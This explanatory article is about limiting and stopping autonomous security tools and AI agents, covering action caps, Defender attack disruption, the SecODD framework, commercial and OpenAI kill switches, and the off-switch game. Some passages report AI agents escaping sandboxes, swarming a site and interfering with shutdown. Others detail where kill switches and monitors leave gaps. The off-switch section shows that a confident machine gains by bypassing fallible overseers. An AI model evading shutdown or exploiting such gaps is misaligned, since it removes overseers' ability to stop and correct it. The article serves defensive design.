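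A fast tool with little authority can be easier to control than a slow one with a lot. Suppose one program throttles thousands of suspicious website visitors a minute, and each throttle expires after 60 seconds. If the program goes wrong, staff can switch it off and every throttle will be gone within a minute. Another program can reset every password in the company. It runs twice a year and waits for a manager's approval each time, but a single mistaken approval locks out the whole staff. An organisation worried about a fast tool can therefore often remove some of its permissions without slowing it down.

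### How many actions happen before a stop

A faulty tool keeps acting until somebody notices, decides to stop it, and gets the command to every copy. If the tool completes *r* actions a minute and these three steps take *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ minutes, the number of actions before the stop is

*N* = *r* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃).

Suppose a tool is wrongly disabling 30 accounts a minute. Staff take 4 minutes to notice and 6 to decide to stop it, and the stop command takes another 2 minutes to spread, so the tool disables 360 accounts. Choosing in advance who may stop the tool might cut the decision to one minute and the total to 210 accounts. Making the stop command instant instead would only cut the total to 300.

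A cap on how many accounts the tool may disable before a person renews its permission helps far more. With a cap of 50, the tool reaches the limit after 100 seconds, and the damage stays at 50 accounts however long people take to respond. The login service should enforce the cap, because a fault in the tool could also break the tool's own counter.

The cap can stop the tool too early in a real attack. If an intruder has stolen 80 accounts, the tool stops at 50 and leaves 30 in use. An intruder who knows the limit could also set off 50 false alarms first and then work undisturbed. The tool should therefore page somebody as soon as it reaches the cap. A cap also counts every account equally, so the organisation needs a separate rule to protect its last few administrator accounts.

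In April 2025, an automatic process quickly locked some Microsoft customers out of their accounts. Microsoft had found that it was wrongly logging some users' refresh tokens, the credentials that keep a person logged in. When it cancelled those tokens, it accidentally generated alerts that the users' passwords might have leaked. *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) traces one blocked account through the audit log. At 05:00:42 UTC on Saturday 19 April, a Microsoft process created a new application in the organisation's login system. By 05:01, that application had cancelled the account's existing logins. The owner discovered the block later that morning, when they could not sign in to the chat program Teams, and cleared it by resetting the password.

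TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* describes reports of mass lockouts at various organisations. Microsoft said the alerts went out over a five-hour period, but it dated them a day later than the audit log did. Neither source gives the number of people affected. The incident shows that noticing the problem can take up most of the delay, since people who are asleep on a Saturday do not try to log in. Customers could unblock their own users but could not stop the process that sent the alerts, because it ran at Microsoft.

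### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft's Defender products, is designed to act without approval. According to Microsoft, it first combines signals from computers, logins, email and cloud applications into a single incident, then identifies the accounts and machines that the attacker controls, and finally contains or disables them. Its main actions differ considerably in reach.

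| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Contain a device | Blocks communication with the suspicious machine |
| Contain an IP address (preview) | Blocks traffic from a malicious address linked to a machine that Defender does not manage |
| Isolate a device (preview) | Cuts the machine off from almost everything except security services, for a limited time |
| Contain a user | Restricts the account's logins, file access and connections on protected machines, but leaves the account enabled |
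| Disable a user | Suspends the account in the organisation's login systems |

Automatic attack disruption is on by default, including in Defender for Business, the version of Defender for smaller companies. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how an administrator can exempt particular accounts, groups of devices or network addresses, but advises against doing so. The portal has no switch for the whole feature, so a customer who wants to opt out has to open a support case and explain why. They will still receive the alerts.

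Two details could mislead an administrator trying to restrain attack disruption. Device groups have automation levels, and Microsoft describes one "semi" level as requiring approval for all remediation actions, but it states elsewhere that attack disruption still acts without approval at the semi level. Only "no automated response" exempts the group. Attack disruption also works whether Defender Antivirus is active or passive, so it may still be running in an organisation that has moved to another vendor's antivirus.

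Staff can undo any of these actions from the incident or the Action center. In Defender for Business this requires the Security Administrator role. If the software has disabled the account of the only person with that role, nobody in the company can undo the action. An emergency account exempt from attack disruption would solve this, but if an intruder stole that account, attack disruption would not disable it.

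Microsoft's main assurance is that these actions are at least 99% precise, meaning that no more than about one in 100 is a false alarm. The company bases the figure on real use. It tests new detectors without letting them act, then releases them gradually. But Microsoft itself decides which alarms were false, partly using machine-learning output. The figure is also an average, which gives little information about how errors cluster. Errors that would be a nuisance if spread over thousands of customers could stop a company's work if they all happened there on one morning.

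Even a correct detection can lead to a harmful response. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) examines how an attacker could cause a security tool to lock out the organisation it protects. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), Enriquez built a test network with 18 user accounts and imitated an intruder using several of them. Defender disabled all 18, including the domain administrator's, and nobody could use the domain.

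This was one laboratory test on a very small network, and Microsoft declined to comment on it. If the result applies more widely, the precision figure doesn't capture the problem, because an intruder really was active and the alarms may all have counted as correct. Enriquez recommends safeguards that consider an account's privileges, and limits on the total effect. A cap of five disabled accounts would have left 13 working.

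Microsoft has since extended the feature with "predictive shielding", which restricts accounts and machines that an attack is likely to reach next. This can protect an administrator's account before anyone steals it. It also makes mistakes harder to recognise, because when an attacker never reaches a restricted account, the restriction may have stopped them or may have been unnecessary.

### Two correct programs working against each other

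Microsoft warns customers that other automation may undo what attack disruption has done. Its example is a program that regularly checks that every current employee has an enabled account. During an attack, the program might re-enable an account that attack disruption had disabled.

Suppose an intruder is using a sales manager's account, and a staff-records program runs every 15 minutes:

1. At 10:02 the security tool detects the intruder and disables the account.
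2. At 10:15 the records program finds a current employee without a working account and enables it.
3. The intruder logs in again. The security tool needs four minutes of new activity to be confident, and disables the account at 10:19.
4. At 10:30 the records program enables it again.

The intruder has the account for four minutes in every 15, or 96 minutes over six hours, which may be plenty of time to copy files. If the records program ran every minute, the intruder would have even more time, at least four minutes in every five.

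Each program works correctly on its own. The security tool disables stolen accounts, and the records program gives employees access. Each would pass tests run on it alone, and both logs would show a series of successful actions. Someone would have to compare the two logs to see the loop.

An administrator can run into the same conflict. If they re-enable an account after a false alarm but the cause of the alarm remains, the tool may disable the account again. A simple remedy is a "security hold" that both programs have to check. The security tool sets the hold when it disables an account, the records program leaves held accounts alone, and only an authorised person can remove the hold. Staff can also see from the hold which program disabled the account.

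### SecODD: setting the limits in advance

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes a more general set of limits for autonomous cyber defence, meaning defensive software that chooses and carries out responses without a person approving each one. It borrows the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars. A manufacturer might allow a car to drive itself only on motorways in good weather. Similarly, an organisation using defensive software declares where it may act alone.

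The declaration covers four dimensions: the asset, the time, the sensitivity of the data and the response. In symbols,

ODD ⊆ *A* × *T* × *D* × *P*,

where the right-hand side is every possible combination and the ODD is the permitted subset. With four kinds of asset, four kinds of time, three levels of data and seven responses, there would be 336 combinations. The organisation can permit the isolation of a laptop at any hour but the isolation of a server only under supervision. Kang and colleagues give this example for a company's SOC:

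| Dimension | Software may act alone | Software may not act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Machines outside production, test accounts | Production login roles, customer-facing services |
| Time | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, new releases, change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Response | Observe, alert, throttle, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the organisation, change policy across several organisations |

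An additional rule allows exceptions. For example, it might temporarily let the software isolate a production server if there are strong signs of ransomware and a recent check found the system's own components trustworthy.

The software is always in one of four states:

- **Advisory**: it proposes an action and a person approves it.
- **Reversible**: it acts alone, provided that people can undo the action within a set time.
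- **High-impact**: it takes serious actions that somebody has authorised in advance, and a person must review them afterwards.
- **Halt**: it stops, and keeps only the minimum permissions.

SecODD also makes human oversight measurable by defining an intervention probability, which is the chance that a qualified person overrides the software within a time limit, given the software's state and the time of day. Staff estimate it from response records, the availability of the override controls, and confirmation that somebody is on call. An organisation may find that the probability is high on weekday afternoons and low at 3 a.m., which would justify giving the software less authority at night.

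Every reversible action must have a rehearsed rollback, and every high-impact action must have a documented fallback. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the software may not act alone until it passes a new test. A qualified operator must also be able to halt the software through at least two independent channels. Two channels that each fail 1% of the time would fail together only once in 10,000 attempts if their failures are independent. But if both depend on the same login service and it is down 1% of the time, the operator will be unable to use either channel at least that often.

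Kang and colleagues combine the duties in a "Mitigation Safe Harbor" with seven conditions. The organisation must declare its limits, provide human review, obtain independent tests, keep tamper-evident logs, install critical updates on time, rehearse overrides and rollbacks, and report incidents after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days. Meeting these conditions would be evidence of due care but would not give the organisation legal immunity.

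#### A false alarm, step by step

One of the two scenarios in Kang and colleagues is a false ransomware alarm, illustrated here with invented numbers. At 02:00 on a Sunday, an online shop starts an approved migration that renames 60,000 files on its order server. Mass renaming looks like ransomware. The limits in the table don't allow the software to isolate this server without human approval, because the server is customer-facing and a migration is under way. The software switches to the advisory state and proposes isolation. An analyst phones the migration team and rejects the proposal six minutes later, and the shop stays open.

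Now suppose the shop never gave the software its migration schedule or marked the server as customer-facing. The software isolates the server at 02:03. The shop allows 10 minutes for an override, and the analyst orders one at 02:11. The rollback takes 10 minutes, so the server returns at 02:21. At £20,000 an hour, the 18-minute outage costs £6,000.

An auditor then makes four checks:

- **Limits**: fail, because the shop's declaration made no provision for the migration.
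- **Evidence**: pass. The shop has 57 of the 60 required records, or 95%, which just meets the suggested minimum.
- **Human intervention**: pass. Qualified analysts met the 10-minute limit in 39 of 40 night-time drills, a probability of 0.975. The test requires 95%.
- **Recovery**: pass, because staff had rehearsed the rollback.

SecODD combines the results in a score for the deploying organisation's accountability:

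*L* = *α* × (1 if the action was outside the limits) + *β* × (1 − intervention probability) + *γ* × (1 if a safe-harbour condition failed).

The organisation or its regulator chooses the weights. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and no failed safe-harbour condition, the score is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.025, or about 0.51. Nearly all of the score comes from the missing limits, so the shop should connect its migration schedule to the software before it hires more night staff. The score has no unit and doesn't determine damages. It is useful only for comparing incidents under the same weights.

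Kang and colleagues suggest three fixes. The software should advise but not act when information about planned changes is missing, it should need two independent signs of ransomware before isolating anything, and it should lose its authority to act after repeated false alarms on the same kind of machine.

In their second scenario, clocks drift during maintenance and make many one-time login codes fail. The software misclassifies the failures as an attack with stolen passwords and revokes everyone's credentials. They would remove the software's power to revoke credentials across the whole organisation and use milder measures instead, such as rate limits or an extra login check.

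The framework is carefully designed, but Kang and colleagues evaluate it only on these two scenarios. They state that they did not measure any deployed SOC and that the thresholds need calibration. The first scenario also shows that the framework's classification of actions is ambiguous. In the original version, the software freezes a service principal, an account that programs use to log in, and Kang and colleagues class the whole response as reversible. Elsewhere, they give freezing a service principal on a critical system as their example of a high-impact action. High-impact actions on customer-facing systems need two approvals, so the check on human intervention might have failed. Organisations will probably disagree about how to classify such cases too, and the classification determines how much the software may do alone.

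### Do attackers leave time for approval?

The advisory state worked well in the false alarm. If the renaming had been real ransomware, it would have had six more minutes to encrypt files while the analyst was on the phone. Supporters of greater autonomy argue that attackers now move too fast for a person to approve each response.

Microsoft reports that AI has cut parts of an attack, such as finding passwords and moving between machines, from days to minutes, and concludes that defenders must invest in AI too (Coker, 2026). It gives an example of a successful automatic response at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team. By Microsoft's timeline, two detectors raised alarms at 09:23:20 about a malicious program on one computer. The software decided to isolate the computer at 09:25:02 and finished doing so at 09:25:28, 128 seconds after the first alarm. Nobody at QNET had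 to do anything, and the attack did not spread.

The case shows that the software works quickly, but it doesn't show that a person would have been too late, because the attacker had not tried to reach another machine. According to the timeline, the malicious file was opened between 08:30 and 09:22, so the malicious program may have had up to 53 minutes before any alarm, and a faster response to the alarm could not have recovered that time.

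In a September 2026 article, Marcus Hutchins (MalwareTech) rejects the claim that AI has made attacks so fast that only AI can stop them. He points out that automated attacks are decades old. In 2003, the number of machines infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds. Language models are slow by comparison, and he calculates that one would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to assess a text as long as his article.

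According to CrowdStrike, human intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they broke into to another machine or a more powerful account. The fastest took 27 seconds. The average had been falling steadily since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so AI cannot explain the whole trend.

Hutchins also argues that AI speeds up the wrong step. An organisation has to sort the alert, declare an incident, agree on a response and carry it out. If the last steps take 30 minutes, the average intruder wins even when software assesses the alert in a millisecond. This argument is strong, and the formula for *N* supports it, since shortening one delay leaves the others unchanged.

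But Hutchins still wants some responses to be automatic. He recommends that software immediately isolate the machine and lock the credentials when it raises an alert of a kind that has few false positives, such as one for passwords stolen from a computer's memory. Staff can reconnect a laptop later, he writes, but "you can't un-ransom a network". He and Microsoft agree that software should sometimes act first, but they disagree about whether it needs advanced AI to decide when.

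In the QNET timeline, the software spent 102 of its 128 seconds combining and assessing the alarms, and 26 seconds isolating the machine. A fixed rule that acted on the first alarm might have finished in about 26 seconds, just ahead of the fastest intruder that CrowdStrike recorded. Microsoft's approach would have been slower than that intruder but much faster than the average one. The 102 seconds of checking should reduce wrongful isolations, so the better choice depends on how reliable the first alarm is.

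Hutchins's claim that AI-automated attacks are extremely rare has held up less well. Microsoft had already cited JadePuffer, a campaign researchers identified in July 2026, as an example of the move towards fully autonomous attacks. In November, Otto reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) that the hackers had used an AI system called exploit_agent. Arghire adds in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026) that attackers are using groups of AI agents to speed up multi-stage intrusions.

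These cases show that automated AI attacks happen, but not that they are common. They also support part of Hutchins's advice, because Google found that the tools gave up stealth for speed and left noisy traces, which ordinary detection rules may catch. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a system that produced attack code from patches without human help. This gives defenders less time to install a patch, but does not by itself shorten the time between a break-in and its spread, when an analyst would be considering whether to isolate affected systems.

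Whether to act before approval depends on the response as well as the attacker. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *B* the expected extra damage if the software waits for approval during a real attack, and *W* the cost of a wrongful action until staff undo it. By the same reasoning as for obeying a stop command, acting first is better on average when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *B*).

Suppose an intruder has a 30% chance of spreading during the wait and would then do £1 million of damage, so *B* is £300,000.

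| Response (invented figures) | Cost if wrong | Act first if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate one laptop | £100 | 0.03% |
| Isolate the order server | £6,000 | 2% |
| Disable every account | £2 million | 87% |

For a laptop, Hutchins's advice to act first holds even if most alarms are false, as long as staff can release the laptop quickly. The advice is much less convincing for all the organisation's accounts at once. If disabling them all would cost £30 million and lock out the people who could undo it, the share of alarms that must be real to justify acting first would rise to 99%, the precision that Microsoft reports for typical actions.

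Hutchins prefers measures that make a fast response less important. Windows can keep credentials in a protected area where an intruder on the machine cannot read them, and firewall rules can stop office computers from connecting to each other. If such measures cut the chance of spread during the wait from 30% to 3%, *B* falls to £30,000 and the threshold for isolating the order server rises from 2% to 17%, so more responses can wait for a person.

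Ndichu and colleagues conclude from their survey that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous AI decisions in security-critical work. This conclusion is compatible with using narrow, tested rules to isolate single machines automatically. It applies most strongly to software that chooses among serious responses by itself.

### Operators who lose practice

People still have to take over when automation fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explains why automation makes this harder. She was writing mainly about chemical plants and power stations, where computers ran normal operations and people handled emergencies. Designers automated the work they understood and left the rest to operators, who then had few chances to practise, even though emergencies demand more skill than normal operations.

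Bainbridge identified a problem with context as well as skill. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Somebody who has to take over suddenly from a computer has no such preparation. In the example of the tool that disables 30 accounts a minute, the six minutes for a decision assumed an analyst who already understood the situation. If that analyst first needs 20 minutes to work out what the tool is doing, the total delay rises from 12 minutes to 32, and the tool disables 960 accounts without the cap but still 50 with it.

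CSO Online reports a similar incident from the spring of 2025, citing Enriquez's paper. An employee entered a password on a fake website, and within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The containment worked, but analysts who had not followed it did not realise that their own tool was responsible. They thought an intruder was spreading through the network and called in the security leadership.

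Watching the tool more closely does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Asking operators to keep a written log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The organisation bought the computer to decide faster and with more information than a person can, so a person cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

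*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents. An agent that asks for approval at every step can cause "approval fatigue", in which people approve requests without reading them, but if it rarely asks, people lose track of what it is doing and are unprepared when it does. The paper recommends deliberate pauses at important decisions, displays that help people recover their understanding, rotation of reviewers, and regular practice of the underlying work. It is a position paper that draws much of its evidence from programming and writing, and it does not measure how quickly security analysts lose their skills.

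Analysts in a SOC will probably lose less skill than operators in a chemical plant. Bainbridge notes that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience, and analysts investigate alerts all day. QNET's parent company says that automatic containment lets its staff spend more time finding the causes of attacks, which should help them maintain some of their skills. The skill most at risk is the one the software has taken over, which is deciding under pressure whether to cut off a machine and reversing that decision when it is wrong.

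High precision means analysts rarely get this practice. Suppose a company's software acts to contain 20 suspected attacks a month with 99% precision. On average, it makes one mistake every five months. If ten analysts share the work equally, each will handle a wrongful containment about once in four years. Bainbridge writes that perhaps the final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

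She suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. A SOC could put the tool in advisory mode on a group of low-risk laptops for one shift a week and let analysts decide whether to isolate each one. Simulated incidents could cover rarer cases, including one in which the tool is at fault and the analysts don't know it. These exercises would also provide the override times that SecODD requires.

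Practice cannot help when a failure unfolds in seconds. Bainbridge says such cases need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says, nobody should build the process. A tool that can disable every account in a minute needs an automatic cap, or it should not have that power.

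## Kill switches for AI agents

A cap limits the damage an AI agent can do before staff step in, but staff still need a way to stop the agent. Several companies released or announced kill switches for AI agents in 2026. These products work in different ways, partly because an agent is rarely a single program on a single machine.

### Where staff can cut an agent off

An AI agent's program typically runs on one of the company's servers, while its language model runs elsewhere, often at another company. The program carries out the model's decisions by logging in to other systems. Staff can interrupt this process at five points.

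| Cut-off point | What stops at once | What may carry on | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process (the agent's running program) | The agent's next step | Jobs it has handed to other software; helper agents; a new copy, if a scheduler starts one | Whoever runs the machine |
| Access to the model | New decisions by the model | Scripts already running; an agent that can switch to another model | Whoever runs the gateway to the model, or the model's provider |
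| Credentials | New logins | Sessions already open; work that needs no login | The login service, and any outside service that gave the agent a key |
| Network connection | Contact with other machines | Work on the agent's own machine; jobs queued elsewhere | The network team, or whoever manages the endpoint agent |
| Computing resources | Everything on those servers | Copies on other servers | The data centre or cloud provider |

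Changes the agent has already made stay in place whichever point staff choose.

Queued jobs are easy to overlook. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that intruders have stolen 200 accounts. It uses the company's orchestration software to queue a job disabling each one. The software disables 30 accounts a minute. One minute later, an analyst cuts off the agent's access to its model. The agent can't make any more decisions, but the orchestration software doesn't need the model, so it disables the other 170 accounts in under six minutes. Ending the agent's process wouldn't stop the jobs either, and neither would revoking the agent's credentials if the orchestration software uses its own. To stop the remaining jobs, the analyst has to know about the queue and pause it.

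Stopping an agent does not stop the helper agents it has started if they have their own processes and credentials. If the agent and its helpers all reach their model through one gateway, closing the gateway stops them together, but it also stops every healthy agent that uses it.

Some agents start again because an event in another system keeps triggering them. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a feature that detects, and can disable, triggers that repeatedly start agents on the same records. The feature is mainly meant to avoid wasted spending, so a buyer who sees "kill switch" in a product description should check what it stops.

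Cutting off computing resources is the most thorough method on any one server, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single place to shut them off. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence, so withdrawing the licence would stop whatever was running on them. It said existing versions of this technology would need stronger protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate.

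### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

CrowdStrike released its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026 as part of Falcon Guardian, its product for securing AI agents. Two months earlier, a CrowdStrike executive named Shipley had told SiliconANGLE that the company had no kill switch, at least in the form customers might expect.

CrowdStrike's descriptions of the switch differ. On its release page, the company describes it as a feature of the endpoint agent that terminates malicious AI agents and prevents them from running again anywhere in the organisation, but warns that the page may cover unreleased features. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reported on the day of the launch that the switch could only block an agent's access to its models, through CrowdStrike's own gateway or a connected third-party one. Termination on the endpoint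 was due "soon", with no date given, and controls for cloud systems, identities and browsers were still in development.

CrowdStrike's product page describes a gateway switch that cuts off designated models and providers, with enforcement by type of agent "coming soon". If that is all the gateway can do for now, a company with ten agents on one model would have to stop all ten to stop one. An agent that reaches its model without going through the gateway would keep working after the switch was used.

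CrowdStrike's release page also lists two features that may be more useful for AI agents that do security work. Analysts can pause or stop an agent mid-task, and the agent waits for approval before it uses a sensitive tool.

### MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells software that connects business applications. Its Agent Kill Switch offers finer control, according to MuleSoft's announcement. An operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a customer's whole account. A soft stop lets work in progress finish, while a hard stop cuts off the agent's traffic immediately. A soft stop would suit an agent halfway through moving a mailbox, but an agent that is disabling accounts would need a hard stop.

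MuleSoft also promises that the switch revokes the agent's tokens, and that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". A "Restore" command returns the agent to its earlier state, so that a false alarm wastes "a few seconds". Both actions affect only the agent itself, so in the example above, stopping or restoring it would not re-enable any accounts.

MuleSoft's instructions for administrators, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describe a narrower control. It works only on gateways that customers run themselves, and it blocks an agent from reaching a model through a "model proxy", the gateway's front end for that model. Administrators have to apply the kill switch policy to each proxy separately. If an agent uses four proxies and only three have the policy, it can still reach a model through the fourth.

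Stopping an agent also depends on identifying it correctly. One policy flags suspicious agents and another blocks them, and both take the agent's name from its login token. If an administrator configures the two policies to read different parts of the token, staff may flag one name and block another. The match is exact, so one wrong character in a manually entered name would leave the agent running.

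Nothing happens until a person has reviewed the flagged activity, which protects healthy agents but adds a delay. By default, the detection policy also waits an hour before sending another alert about the same kind of behaviour by the same agent. If an analyst misses the first alert, the agent could go on leaking personal data for an hour before the next one. Administrators can shorten the interval to one minute, but this produces more alerts.

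### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI built its system for its own research, not for sale. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from a Chinese news site, sets out how it works:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model under study.
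2. If it finds a possible problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job itself, depending on the risk.
3. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
4. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not.

The 35-second delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions that lets the software run without checking permissions with Control Room every time. A job can keep running on a stored permission until the cache updates. OpenAI aims to make the stop immediate.

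Control Room fails closed. If it breaks down, is switched off or is tampered with, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until it works again. An agent therefore gains nothing by disabling it. OpenAI can accept this because interrupting research mostly means lost time and money. The same design would be risky for an agent that protects a hospital's network, because anyone who crashed the control system would also remove the network's defence. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company handles its public services separately.

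*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, September 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox, an environment meant to seal it off. A 35-second stop would have ended the incident much sooner only if staff had already noticed the agent and decided to act. OpenAI has since tried to shorten the decision. According to Axios, staff who receive an alert must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If they use the full 30 minutes, the technical stop accounts for only about 2% of the delay, so making it instant would hardly matter. The speed of the stop matters much more when the monitoring model pauses a job by itself.

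### What independent tests would show

No independent tests of these three mechanisms appear to have been published. The analysts quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) expected that only extensive use in live systems would show whether CrowdStrike's switch works. MuleSoft's statement that the kill order holds against an evasive agent is therefore a sales claim, and OpenAI's 35-second figure is self-reported.

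A useful test would be fairly easy to run. A tester could start 100 agents, give some a second credential, a queue of jobs or a scheduled restart, trigger the kill switch, and count how many agents were still changing anything a minute later and the next morning. Even if all 100 stopped, the switch might be unreliable, because one that failed on 3% of agents at random would still stop all 100 about one time in 20.

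### When the kill switch is the problem

A kill switch built into a privileged security platform is a security tool, so it can fail or be misused like any other. CrowdStrike plans to terminate AI agents through its endpoint agent, the product behind the mass crash of July 2024. Cloudflare's outage of December 2025 began with a kill switch. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said the effectiveness of CrowdStrike's switch depends partly on whether an attacker has compromised the security infrastructure itself, according to a CSO Online article quoted by Slashdot.

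A kill switch might fail, so staff need another way to stop the agent, and that method might fail too. An intruder could also use the switch to stop a company's defensive agents just before an attack. MuleSoft lets staff trigger its switch from chat programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. This is convenient for an on-call engineer, but someone with a stolen chat account might then be able to stop an agent, unless the switch requires further proof of identity.

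Adding a second independent kill switch makes a failed stop much less likely, as with SecODD's two halt channels, but it also increases the risk of stopping healthy agents by mistake. If each switch wrongly stops them in one year out of 50, having two raises that to about one year out of 25. Whether a second switch is worthwhile depends on how much the organisation relies on its agents.

In practice, the regress can end with a shutdown method that is simple enough to test thoroughly and shares nothing with the methods before it. For example, somebody can disconnect the power to a server in the company's own building. This does not require recognising a rogue agent or interpreting a policy, so it has far fewer ways to fail than a security platform. But it is crude, and a company that rents its servers would need the cloud provider's help.

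### Containment instead of a kill switch

Some critics think kill switches get too much attention. The summary of Smith's (2026) opinion piece, *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, reads, "The kill switch is dead. Containment isn't." Containment means limiting in advance what an agent can reach, so that it can do little harm even if nobody stops it.

The main argument for containment is that nobody uses a kill switch on an agent that seems to be behaving well. Axios describes a test by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which automated monitoring looked for 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. The monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight every time, so on average it caught between 9 and 19 per trial. A kill switch would not have helped against the attacks it missed, whereas a limit on the agent's permissions works whether or not anyone notices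 the attack. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to detect.

Even after a prompt alarm, stopping an agent comes too late to prevent some effects. Kaushik called the kill switch an "emergency brake, not a rewind button", because it may not undo the effects of data the agent has read, messages it has sent or transactions it has begun. Containment could have kept the data out of the agent's reach.

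CrowdStrike also sells a containment service. Shipley told SiliconANGLE that it gives each agent its own identity, with access that lasts only as long as the task and never exceeds that of the person who started it. He cited an incident earlier in 2026 in which he estimated that 1,000 or more agents swarmed against Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He argued that separate, limited identities would have prevented such agents from working together on systems they had no right to use, but said the approach was not foolproof.

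The Hugging Face incident is also the best evidence against the critics, because OpenAI's models had already escaped a sandboxed test environment before they reached the site. The agent that Stan reported on had left a sandbox too. Once an agent has escaped, somebody has to stop it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) therefore combines sandboxes during research with monitoring, blocking and incident response.

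Containment can also make a stop more reliable. Suppose an agent's credentials last 15 minutes and it must request new ones from the login service. If the kill switch fails, staff can set the login service to reject those requests, and the agent will lose its access within 15 minutes even if it ignores every command. However, a login outage of more than 15 minutes would also stop every healthy agent. Short-lived credentials don't stop jobs that the agent has already passed to other software, so staff would still have to clear the queue.

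### The off-switch game

The agent discussed so far has not been trying to keep itself running. Some experiments have found AI models interfering with their own shutdown, and Axios notes that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues examine when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

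A machine that is certain its goal is right has a reason to resist shutdown even if it does not fear death, because being switched off would prevent it from reaching the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore consider a machine that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The machine can act immediately and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either permit it or switch the machine off.

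Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Only the person knows which value is correct.

- **Acting immediately** is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- **Switching itself off** is worth 0.
- **Deferring** is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person permits the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

The machine does best by deferring, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally if the person always chooses correctly. Deferring is then never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, because the person's decision gives the machine information it lacks.

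The result weakens when the person makes mistakes. Suppose the person chooses wrongly with probability *ε*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *ε*) − 0.4 × 20 × *ε* = 6 − 14*ε*.

An error rate of 10% reduces the value of deferring from 6 to 4.6. Above about 43%, the value is negative and the machine does better to switch itself off, which is a safe failure. The danger arises when the machine is confident enough that acting immediately looks good. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −20 while the probability that the action is good varies.

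| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Defer if the person's error rate is below | Defer if the chance of a forged stop is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | 2% |

A machine that is 99% confident does better by bypassing a person who errs more than about 2% of the time. Moosmann and colleagues tested security analysts, who misjudged 17% of alarms. If a machine estimated the same error rate for the person at its off switch, it would narrowly defer at 90% confidence but not at 99%. A machine that is completely certain defers only to a person who never errs. If its confidence is mistaken, it bypasses the person who could have corrected it.

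A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, and give the probability that the person permits an action of value *U* as

1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)),

where a larger *β* means a less reliable person. With *β* = 5, the person wrongly blocks the good action 12% of the time but wrongly permits the bad one only 2% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 5.1 in the first example, close to the 6 that a perfect judge would give.

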